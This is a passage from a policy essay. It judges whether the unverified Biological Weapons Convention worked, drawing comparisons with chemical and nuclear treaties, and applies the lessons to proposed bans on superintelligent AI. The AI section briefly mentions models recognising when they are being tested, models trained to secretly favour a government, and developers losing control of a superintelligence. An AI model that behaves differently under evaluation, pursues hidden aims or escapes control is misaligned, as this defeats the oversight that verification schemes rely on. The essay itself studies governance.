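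The violators also behaved as if exposure would harm them. Soviet officials kept lying after Pasechnik had told the British what he knew. When Alibek, then a senior manager in the program, delivered a draft reply to the first Western protest, a deputy foreign minister told him that "none of what is written here is true". The Soviet government sent denials anyway. It may have feared disgrace, or only the loss of the program and of Western trust in other negotiations. The available papers do not show which of these motives was at work.

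North Korea denies having biological weapons, yet it announces its nuclear tests and boasts of its warheads despite the heavy sanctions they have brought. No government defends biological weapons in public, even one that cares so little for foreign opinion. This is good evidence that the norm controls what governments admit. The difference is also partly practical, because a nuclear arsenal deters only if others know about it, while a biological one deters poorly even if they do.

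### Why the United States did not rearm

The American decision not to rearm after Moscow's admission, which Bentley cites as a sign of the taboo's strength, was easy by 1992. The 1980s were a better test, because the Reagan administration was already spending heavily on new weapons and believed that the Soviet Union was cheating. It could soon have rearmed legally, since a party may withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The United States stayed in, and no party has ever withdrawn.

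After an eighteen-year pause, the Reagan administration resumed making chemical weapons in 1987. The army wanted them, and owning them was still legal. The administration did not resume making biological weapons, which were illegal and had drawn little interest from the army since 1969. The norm against biological weapons and their limited military usefulness would each explain this difference equally well.

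The United States could also respond lawfully to a biological threat by building up its defences. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, it committed almost $30 billion to defence against bioterrorism within four years, according to the foreword to Leitenberg's 2005 study. Because it could afford that spending and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, it gave up very little by obeying the ban.

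The restraint of poorer or weaker countries is more informative, because they had fewer alternatives to biological weapons. Sweden and Finland learned in 1992 that the Soviet Union, their huge neighbour, had spent two decades building such weapons. Neither country is known to have started a program in response, even though neither had nuclear weapons or belonged to NATO. They may have found biological weapons repugnant, or thought them useless for defending their own territory. The collapse of the Soviet Union had also just made both countries safer.

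## Comparison with chemical weapons and other treaties

Chemical weapons are the closest comparison to biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of both, and people have long thought of both as forms of poisoning. But armies wanted chemical weapons more. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also has the checks that the BWC lacks. Parties must declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit these sites. Comparing the two weapons may show how much military usefulness and inspections matter when the stigma is roughly the same.

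### Use since 1925

Governments have used chemical weapons much more often than biological ones. Poor Toulabi lists Italy's attacks in Ethiopia and Libya, Japan's in China, American use in Vietnam, Iraq's attacks on Iran and on its own Kurdish and Shia citizens, and the Syrian government's attacks during the country's civil war. The American case is disputed because the chemicals were herbicides and tear gas, which the US government said the Geneva Protocol did not cover. The only comparable use of biological weapons was Japan's campaign in China.

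Chemical weapons carry a stigma similar to that of biological weapons, but states have not shown similar restraint in using them. Most victims of chemical attacks had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. In the Second World War, by contrast, the main powers held large stocks of gas and did not use them against one another, and Poor Toulabi considers the threat of retaliation in kind an important reason. If governments hold back against enemies who can retaliate but attack those who can't, they are treating the weapon as an option to be weighed, which a taboo in the strict sense would prevent.

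Iraq valued chemical weapons far more than biological ones. Poor Toulabi reports that its chemical program employed between 1,500 and 2,000 people from 1981 to 1991 and made about 130,000 munitions, of which Iraq used more than 101,000. Its biological program employed about 100 people and filled 200 bombs and 25 warheads, none of which Iraq used. Saddam Hussein's government evidently had no moral objection to either weapon. Gas helped it stop Iran's massed infantry attacks, whereas the biological weapons were ready only after that war had ended. This contrast supports the utility explanation, but the pattern was not universal. In the 1950s, the American chemical program had about 3,700 staff, hardly more than the biological program.

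### The years when only biological weapons were illegal to own

Between 1972, when the BWC opened for signature, and 1993, when the CWC did, a general treaty banned owning biological weapons, but none banned owning chemical ones. This allows a rough test of the BWC's effect. If it restrained governments, biological programs should have become rarer relative to chemical ones.

By Poor Toulabi's dates, there were four starts of each kind between 1946 and 1971. The chemical ones were in Israel, Egypt, North Korea and Iraq. Between 1973 and 1992 there were again four biological starts, but seven chemical ones, in Chile, Rhodesia, Yugoslavia, Syria, South Africa, Libya and Iran. (These figures leave out states that gave up chemical weapons but kept doing research, and four chemical programs whose starting dates are unknown.)

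The norm explanation predicts this pattern, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence for it. If the treaty had made no difference, a shift at least this large would still occur about 45 per cent of the time. Iran also had a reason to want chemical weapons that was unrelated to the law, since Iraq was using them against Iranian troops.

Five of the seven states that started chemical weapons programs later (Chile, Yugoslavia, Syria, Libya and Iran) had no biological program by Poor Toulabi's coding. Yugoslavia, Libya and Iran already belonged to the BWC when they began their chemical work. These five governments were willing to bear the stigma of chemical weapons but apparently did not pursue biological ones. They are the states the ban is most likely to have restrained, although each may have found chemical weapons more useful. The coding for Iran is open to question because Rafsanjani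 reportedly called for offensive bacteriological weapons.

### What changed when inspectors arrived

The CWC coincided with a much larger fall in the number of possessors than the BWC did. The annual figures in this table are counts of possessor states in each year, based on Poor Toulabi's dates.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| States that pursued them, 1946–2010 | 17 | 10 |
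| States that possessed them, 1946–2010 | 18 | 6 |
| Possessors in the year before the treaty opened for signature | 10 (1992) | 3 (1971) |
| Possessors in the year after it took effect | 5 (1998) | 2 (1976) |
| Possessors in 2010 | 4 | 2 |

Some of the decline in chemical weapons came too early for the treaty to have caused it. Fourteen states possessed them in 1989, and four of those had stopped by 1992. For example, Iraq disarmed under UN orders after losing the Gulf War, and Yugoslavia's military leaders closed their program as the country broke up.

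New programs had also stopped before inspections began. Poor Toulabi finds that no state has started to pursue or acquire chemical weapons since the 1980s, and he dates the last biological start to 1985. If inspections were the reason new programs stopped, chemical starts should have continued until the 1990s, and biological starts perhaps longer. The end of the Cold War is a more likely common cause. The norm against both weapons could also have grown stronger during the long negotiations for the CWC.

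Inspections made a clearer difference to existing stockpiles. The parties to the CWC declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could have confirmed a claim that it had destroyed its biological weapons.

Poor Toulabi looked for combinations of conditions that preceded decisions about chemical weapons, using the same method he applied to biological ones. Of the 14 cases in which a state gave up its chemical weapons, ratifying the CWC accounts for five (China, India, South Korea, Libya and the United States) and a change of regime accounts for another four. In his results, ratifying the CWC was enough by itself, while the BWC appeared only in combination with something else, such as a change of regime. France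 gave up its chemical weapons in 1988 because it expected a ban, and stopped its remaining chemical research in 1993, the year it signed the treaty.

This does not prove that the treaty disarmed five states, for two reasons. First, Poor Toulabi counts a state as having given up its chemical weapons once it declares them and places them under international supervision for destruction. The CWC requires states to do this, so ratifying it and giving up the weapons are nearly the same event. Second, the analysis includes only states that started or stopped possessing chemical weapons. Russia ratified in 1997, and Poor Toulabi codes it as still possessing them after 2010. Because Russia never stopped, it is left out of the analysis and does not count against the finding.

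In two of the five cases, the treaty mainly supplied a procedure for carrying out a decision the government had already made. The United States began destroying its stocks in 1990, before the treaty existed. Libya ratified in 2004 under a bargain with the United States and Britain, giving up its chemical and nuclear programs to escape sanctions. South Korea still does not acknowledge its former weapons, and under a confidentiality agreement the OPCW refers to it only as "an unnamed state party".

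India is the best evidence that inspections matter. In a joint declaration with Pakistan in 1992, it undertook never to possess chemical weapons. Nobody was to check. When the CWC took effect five years later, India declared a stockpile of about a thousand tonnes, which it then destroyed under supervision. The same state had kept its arsenal under an unverified promise and gave it up under a verified one. (It may have wanted to disarm by then anyway, but it could have done so quietly at any time after 1992.)

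Inspections may also remove one reason states want chemical weapons. In Poor Toulabi's results, having a rival with chemical weapons was enough to account for eight of the fourteen decisions to pursue them. A government that sees inspectors destroying its rival's stocks has less need of its own. Rivals with biological weapons also figured in most decisions to pursue those weapons, but without inspections the BWC can't offer the same reassurance.

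### Syria and Russian nerve agents

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. But in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded within seven months that the Syrian government was responsible. The parties to the CWC suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

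Inspectors had therefore removed most of a large arsenal without preventing the government from keeping or making enough for further attacks. They established who was responsible in far less than the fifteen years it took to prove where the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from. But this did not lead to united action, and Russia used its Security Council veto in November 2017 to end the joint investigation.

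Russia's record is more troubling for supporters of inspections. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, almost 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. A similar agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The OPCW's finding could still have been correct, because it covered only declared weapons, and inspectors who count those learn little about a few grams of nerve agent in an undeclared laboratory.

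Under the CWC, any party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. No party is known to have demanded one, not even Britain after the Salisbury poisoning. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and appear to clear the suspect, or that the suspect would demand one in return, as Russia did during the visits to biological facilities in the 1990s.

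The Salisbury poisoning brought a stronger reaction than any exposed biological program. More than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian officials within weeks. But Britain and its allies were responding to an attack that had injured people, not to the discovery of a secret program, so the reaction is better evidence of how states respond to the use of a weapon than of what difference inspectors make.

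### What else differs between the two weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) seems to have been good at removing large arsenals but poor at preventing small, secret ones. Its success with large arsenals would be hard to repeat with biological weapons. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent for the battlefield, which is hard to hide. A biological agent can be grown from a sample, so a violator could destroy its stocks before an inspection and replace them afterwards. Chemical inspections have also failed to stop covert killing, the use for which biological weapons have the most obvious value.

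The treaties also come from different periods. Kelle says the chemical treaty included verification because of worries about compliance with the BWC and the favourable political climate of the late 1980s. The same climate that made inspections acceptable also gave several governments less reason to want chemical weapons. Some of the disarmament that followed would probably have happened under a weaker treaty, though nobody can say how much.

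Chemical manufacturers helped to negotiate the CWC, whereas American drug companies resisted inspections under the BWC. The CWC also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined, which puts a country with a chemical industry at a disadvantage if it stays out. A government that stays out of the BWC faces little consequence beyond embarrassment.

### Whether treaties select their members or change them

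Two weapons are a small sample, but other researchers have studied larger numbers of treaties or countries. The sceptical starting point is *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996). They argued that states comply with most of their treaties because most treaties require little change in behaviour. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In a deep agreement each party gains more by cheating, so stronger punishment is needed to deter it. On their argument, high compliance without enforcement is a sign that an agreement is shallow.

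By this reasoning, the BWC was shallow for the United States, which had already renounced the weapons, and for the many states that never wanted them. It was very deep for the Soviet Union, which would have had to close an expanding program and instead cheated. The theory fits both extremes well, but it is less informative about whether there were states in between, for which compliance meant a real but moderate change.

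Jana von Stein examined the related problem of screening in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that governments that made this promise were more likely to keep payments free. Von Stein modeled which countries signed and which complied together, allowing unmeasured factors to affect both, and most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared. She concluded that the legal commitment had little effect apart from the conditions that led countries to make it.

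Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that von Stein's result depended on strong assumptions about unobservable factors. When they instead compared signatories with non-signatories that closely resembled them, the effect remained. They also pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 states never want a weapon, and all of them join a ban. Of the 20 that do want it, 10 join, and the treaty stops 5 of those from building it. So 5 of the 90 members build the weapon, or about 6 per cent, compared with all 10 non-members. Members look 18 times less likely to build it, mostly because of screening, but the treaty has still prevented 5 of the 20 arsenals that would otherwise exist.

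The dispute was about a rule whose violations economists can observe in published regulations, whereas researchers studying secret weapons have to guess at the violations as well as the motives.

### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most relevant statistical work on weapons concerns the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviews 13 earlier statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

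In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT in each year, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, and compared the two groups. The annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, a reduction of about 83 per cent.

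CSIS considers this strong evidence, provided that the countries did not differ much in ways the model missed. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. But governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide the fact, so a large hidden difference is possible. CSIS suggests that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no statistical method could answer it with the available historical data. It describes three kinds of government that the data record simply as members: one that never wanted the bomb, one that gave it up reluctantly in order to join, and one that inherited membership from its predecessors and regretted it.

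The 83 per cent is close to the 79 per cent lower risk that Poor Toulabi found for members of the BWC. This does not show that inspections add almost nothing, because his figure does not adjust for how likely each state was to join. There are probably too few biological programs to make that adjustment with a matching study like Fuhrmann and Lupu's.

Inspections are also central to most explanations of why the NPT works. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn. Members also receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Any effect the NPT has had is therefore the combined effect of inspections, rewards and a norm, and the BWC offers little besides the norm.

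### Treaties with and without enforcement

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a much broader review, is less encouraging. It found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led a ten-year search for every study that had measured a treaty's effects. His team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 such studies, as he explained for Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

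The team also compared features of treaty design, and only enforcement mechanisms seemed likely to make other kinds of treaty, including security treaties, more effective. Poirier and Hoffman recommend in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that governments add them. The BWC is a security treaty with almost no means of enforcement, so it is among the treaties whose value the team doubts most.

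That verdict may not apply directly to biological weapons. The review could include only treaties whose effects researchers had measured, and pollution and tariffs are much easier to measure than secret weapons programs. An average over many treaties is also a poor guide to any one of them, as the NPT result suggests. Finally, the review found that the treaties that worked did so more through socialisation and norms than through slow legal processes. Defenders of the BWC think it works in a similar way, but most of the successful treaties regulated trade and finance, where a government that breaks the rules can expect to lose business.

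Verification also does not guarantee enforcement. Inspectors can establish that a state has cheated, as they did in Syria, but other governments may be unwilling to punish it. If the review is right, adding inspections to the BWC would help mainly where other governments were prepared to act on the results.

### Public aversion to forbidden weapons

Survey experiments study the norm by measuring how people react to a weapon when researchers hold its practical effects constant. Most have dealt with nuclear or chemical weapons, but in *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested biological weapons alongside both.

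In January 2023 the researchers surveyed 1,046 American adults online. Respondents read about a conflict in which China and Russia confront Japan, and judged possible American strikes on a munitions factory. The strikes differed in the country attacked, the type of weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each respondent rated their approval of 20 strikes on a five-point scale and chose between them in pairs. Because the details varied at random, the researchers could separate people's dislike of a weapon from their dislike of its results.

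| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (points) |
|---|---|
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| 95 per cent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |

Making a strike biological reduced approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" did. A better chance of destroying the factory raised approval of a conventional strike by 0.27 points, but of a biological strike by only about 0.09. This is the pattern to expect from a taboo, since people who find a weapon abhorrent should care little about how well it works. Some respondents still approved of biological strikes, so the aversion was strong but not absolute.

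Chemical and biological weapons scored almost the same, which suggests that their stigma is roughly equal, at least among Americans today. Greater public disgust is therefore unlikely to explain why states have used biological weapons less. The result also suggests that people do not need inspectors to take a ban seriously, although few respondents can have known which treaty provided for inspectors.

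Other experiments have found weaker taboos. *Atomic Aversion*, an earlier study, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness. Allison and colleagues think they found less support for nuclear strikes than that study did partly because they offered people several alternatives. When they gave people a choice between a nuclear strike that would probably succeed and a non-nuclear strike with worse odds, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike. The public's aversion evidently depends on what alternatives are available, as it did for the officials who advised Nixon.

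People may also hide their views on chemical weapons. A summary of research published by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) in Singapore describes a list experiment on the subject. One group says how many statements on a list it agrees with, and a second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. The difference between the averages gives the share of people who support that statement, without anyone having to admit it. About 10 per cent of Americans openly supported using chemical weapons in war, and about 15 per cent more did so privately. The reluctance to say so is evidence of a norm, though some people obey it only in public.

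Soldiers' views are closer to decisions about using weapons. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) compared American troops who had experienced tear gas in basic training with those who had not, and found that those who had were less willing to support using chemical weapons. Disgust can therefore come from direct experience as well as from law, but almost no soldiers have comparable experience of biological weapons.

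These findings are weak evidence about why states did or did not build biological weapons. The experiments mostly test attitudes toward using a weapon, while the BWC's main addition was a ban on owning one. They also measure opinion roughly fifty years after the treaty, so they can't show whether the aversion came from the ban or led to it. Allison and colleagues suggest that memories of the COVID-19 pandemic may have affected the answers.

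Public opinion can influence leaders, and Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which it changed the views of British members of parliament and made military officers more cautious about recommending force. But that influence depends on the public knowing what its government plans. Aversion to the weapons might still restrain a secret program from inside, because its officials and scientists come from the same public. This restraint was limited in the Soviet program, where many scientists objected to the work but continued it.

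## What the case implies for AI prohibitions that cannot be checked

Some legislators and campaigners now want to prohibit certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), and parts of their proposals would be at least as hard to check as the ban on biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the same "dead zone" as biotechnology, because it has many uses and outsiders can't easily tell the dangerous ones from the rest. But some AI prohibitions would be much easier to check than others, and the lessons of the BWC apply less to those.

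### What governments, campaigners and companies have proposed

Most of the proposals aim at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the training of powerful AI models and the research that makes them more capable.

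The draft treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the limit is below what developers had already used. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The drafters admit that there is no political will for such a treaty yet.

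Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bills to ban superintelligent AI outright (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). One American bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act before another "warning shot".

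At the United Nations in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for action but wanted binding measures, including a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI. President Trump told the same gathering that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

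A week later Trump got six American companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the voluntary standards cover protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access to computers, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

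The Accord has some checks, which the BWC lacks, but unlike the BWC it is not legally binding. It also does not prohibit superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

### Which prohibitions leave traces

Large training runs are the easiest thing to check. Scher and colleagues point out that these runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. Governments could follow new chips from the factory, look for unusual power consumption and send inspectors to data centres. Biological weapons have no comparable input to track, since a violator can grow an agent from a small sample. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a closer parallel, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of chemical weapons much as an AI treaty might control chips.

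*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes the opposite view, calling AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because developers can copy a model instantly and train one covertly. It contrasts this with biological weapons, which need facilities that leave physical traces. That contrast seems overstated. Soviet weapons plants passed for medicine factories for years, and a data centre with thousands of chips is at least as conspicuous as a vaccine plant. But the claim of unverifiability is much more plausible for AI work that doesn't need a large data centre.

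| What a treaty might prohibit | Traces it leaves | Main difficulty in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Thousands of chips, heavy power use | Secret data centres |
| Research on better algorithms | Few chips, some code and notes | Experiments too small to find |
| Small training runs | Few chips | The size that matters keeps shrinking |
| Training for a forbidden aim | The same as for lawful training | Nobody can reliably read a model's aims |
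| Secret use inside a company | Records on the company's own computers | Looks like ordinary use |

Algorithmic research looks for methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, or with about 10²¹ FLOP. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored, and it would start monitoring a training run only at ten times that much computation. So about half of the innovations could have come from work that broke neither numerical limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips as small as eight.

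This weakens the limits on training too. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, keeping the same assurance would require cutting the 16-chip limit by a factor of 27, to less than one chip. The draft treaty bans research largely to prevent this, so the chip limit that inspectors can check depends on a research ban that is mostly uncheckable.

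A ban on training a model for a forbidden aim would have the same weakness as Article I of the BWC, which also depends on purpose. Suppose a government agreed not to train a model that secretly favours that government's interests. The chips and the power bill would look the same whether or not it complied. Inspectors could ask to see the training data. Scher mentions proposed methods for proving which data a developer used, but they need more research. Inspectors could also test the finished model, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher and colleagues describe models' inner workings as effectively opaque.

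Secret internal use is a further problem, because a developer can use a model without releasing it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is one of the things Aguirre wants to halt, and it would happen mostly inside companies. Scher suggests software that reads everything a model receives and produces and flags prohibited research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the software would give real confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips.

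Scher lists 28 possible ways of checking or supporting a research ban, including whistleblower rewards, interviews and automated code reviews. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects, but he is uncertain how well the whole system would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic that imperfect methods could work together, though it says most of them are not yet technologically mature.

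### The compliance condition applied to AI

Under the condition introduced earlier, a state complies if its gain from a secret violation, B, is less than pC + N. All four quantities differ for AI.

The gain from violating an AI ban looks far larger than the gain from violating the ban on biological weapons. American officials in 1969 could find no clear military use for lethal biological weapons, but governments expect AI to make them richer as well as stronger. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the parties to a treaty would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. Unlike a secret stock of anthrax, a secret model could also earn a violator money, and the violator would not have to show anyone how the model was trained.

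The United States and China would also each have more to gain from cheating if they expected the other to comply. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued at its old pace, China would catch up in about seven months and then lead. If China stopped and the United States secretly continued, the American lead would grow.

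But B could also be negative. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that building one would probably be a catastrophe for its builders too. A government that fully agreed would have no reason to cheat, just as it would have little reason to release a contagious disease that would spread back to its own population. It would want a treaty only to restrain others. A treaty could change the behaviour only of governments that take the danger seriously but think they might be able to manage it. Their estimate of B depends on the science, so new evidence could raise or lower it.

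The penalty for exposure, C, starts much lower for AI than it did for germ weapons. The BWC's drafters could build on a ban on use that was almost fifty years old and an even older revulsion against poison and disease. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that in AI, by contrast, leading the field brings prestige and holding back looks weak. Basu's account of the White House meeting supports this, since it describes a president who treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

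A new norm may be forming. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Together with the 22-country declaration and the bills, the statement looks like the first of Finnemore and Sikkink's three stages, in which campaigners argue for a new standard and a few governments adopt it. But the United States has not accepted an international ban, and James Lewis writes in an essay for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, that China seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development.

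Finke argues that if a treaty has no strong means of enforcement, great powers comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. He adds that reputation matters more if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain. A state that expected its secret AI project to make it overwhelmingly powerful might not care much what others thought afterwards, whereas no government could have expected anthrax to give it that much power.

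The chance of exposure, p, is more favourable to a ban. Besides chips, a project at today's scale needs people with scarce skills. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for advanced AI, many of them in countries with a free press. He proposes paying whistleblowers as an American financial regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which might have tempted some Soviet scientists to come forward.

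AI itself may remove this advantage. Scher expects that by the time any treaty takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A project that once needed 3,000 people might then need only 50, which would be much safer for a violator, as the earlier arithmetic on whistleblowing showed.

Finally, N is the cost of the work itself when a government has to do it illegally and in secret. Scher guesses that criminalising research on more capable AI would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because investors would withdraw and most researchers would obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative. It presumably applies to companies and individuals, since a government running its own secret project would be unlikely to prosecute its staff.

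Secrecy slowed the Soviet weapons scientists by keeping them apart, and it would probably hinder a large AI project in similar ways. The project would have to buy chips through intermediaries, hide its power supply and do without much outside talent. But the effect may be smaller than it was in biology. Much of what an AI researcher knows can be passed on as code, whereas Soviet laboratories had trouble reproducing one another's results even with the original scientists present. AI companies also keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so secrecy already hampers them to some extent.

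### Binding companies as well as states

Governments and their armies ran the Cold War's biological weapons programs, whereas private companies do most of the leading work in AI. An AI treaty would therefore rely heavily on national laws, as the BWC does under Article IV, and those laws would have to restrain some of the world's richest companies.

In one respect this makes compliance easier to enforce, because a government can prosecute an executive but can't imprison another government. Aguirre's demands include licences for developers, criminal liability for executives and shutting companies out of a market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Each would raise C for a company far above what the Soviet Union faced. Companies also have investors and insurers, and their employees can resign and talk.

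But all of this works only if the government wants its companies to comply. A government that wanted to cheat could ask a company to do the work and then decline to investigate it, much as South Africa used front companies for its biological program. The company's lawful business would also be good cover. For this reason, Scher thinks search warrants would probably have to be international, possibly approved by a judge appointed with the host country's consent.

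### The condition with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why the same treaty could restrain one kind of violation and not another. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a large secret training run. There are no inspectors, but foreign intelligence has an even chance of noticing the chips and the power use. Exposure would cost the government 8, and hiding so large a project costs 3. The right-hand side of the condition is then

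0.5 × 8 + 3 = 7,

which is less than 10, so the government cheats. If inspections raised the chance of exposure to 0.9, the right-hand side would become 0.9 × 8 + 3 = 10.2, and the government would comply, though only just.

Now suppose the same government considers a small secret research project that would bring it 3. The chance of exposure is only 0.05 and hiding the work costs 1, so the right-hand side is

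0.05 × 8 + 1 = 1.4,

and it cheats again. Tripling the chance of exposure would raise this only to 2.2. But if enough scientists refused to take part, or enough officials objected, to raise N from 1 to above 2.6, the government would comply. So the treaty would depend most on a norm among researchers in just the area where inspectors could do least.

Inspections of large runs could also help indirectly. Scher reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly at scale, so a potential violator has to test its discoveries on a large cluster before relying on them. He suggests that inspectors check monitored clusters for methods that nobody had published before the ban. If that stopped the potential violator from using its discoveries at scale, the research might be worth only 1.2 to it instead of 3, and it would comply even though nobody could detect the research.

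This is probably the best reason to think an AI ban could work better than the BWC despite AI's greater value. It would fail if the violator had a large secret data centre, which Scher calls the most difficult challenge, or if algorithms improved so much that a small cluster was enough.

### Whether an AI ban could survive one large violation

The BWC survived an enormous Soviet violation. The United States could tolerate the violation because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and little desire for biological weapons of its own. The Soviet program was dangerous, but it did not by itself make other states' restraint pointless.

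Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence ban would have no such margin, because anyone who built a superintelligence, "anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone". If they are right, the standard for success changes. A ban on biological weapons can be worthwhile if it reduces the number of violators from ten to five, but a ban on superintelligence has to reduce it to zero. Suppose that twenty states could each build one, and that each has only a 2 per cent chance of secretly doing so over ten years. The chance that at least one does is

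1 − 0.98²⁰ = about 33 per cent.

For most treaties, a compliance rate of 98 per cent would be a triumph.

Nuclear deterrence would not help much either. The threat of retaliation can discourage a government from using a weapon, but Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers will lose control of a superintelligence, which nobody would choose to do. The closest biological parallel is the accident at Sverdlovsk, which no such threat could have prevented.

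There would also be less time to discover a violation of an AI ban, which might have to come to light within months to allow a response. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By contrast, the first senior defector from the Soviet program came forward 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

A separate danger is that other states could respond to a violation by abandoning the ban. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty under which features built into AI chips would let each state prove that it was complying. States would comply because they expected others to retaliate against any violation, probably by ceasing to comply themselves, and not because the chips enforced the rules. That threat may deter violations, but carrying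 it out would end the ban. No other state wanted to copy the Soviet violation, partly because biological weapons were not very useful. But governments that learned of a secret AI project would have strong reason to restart their own.

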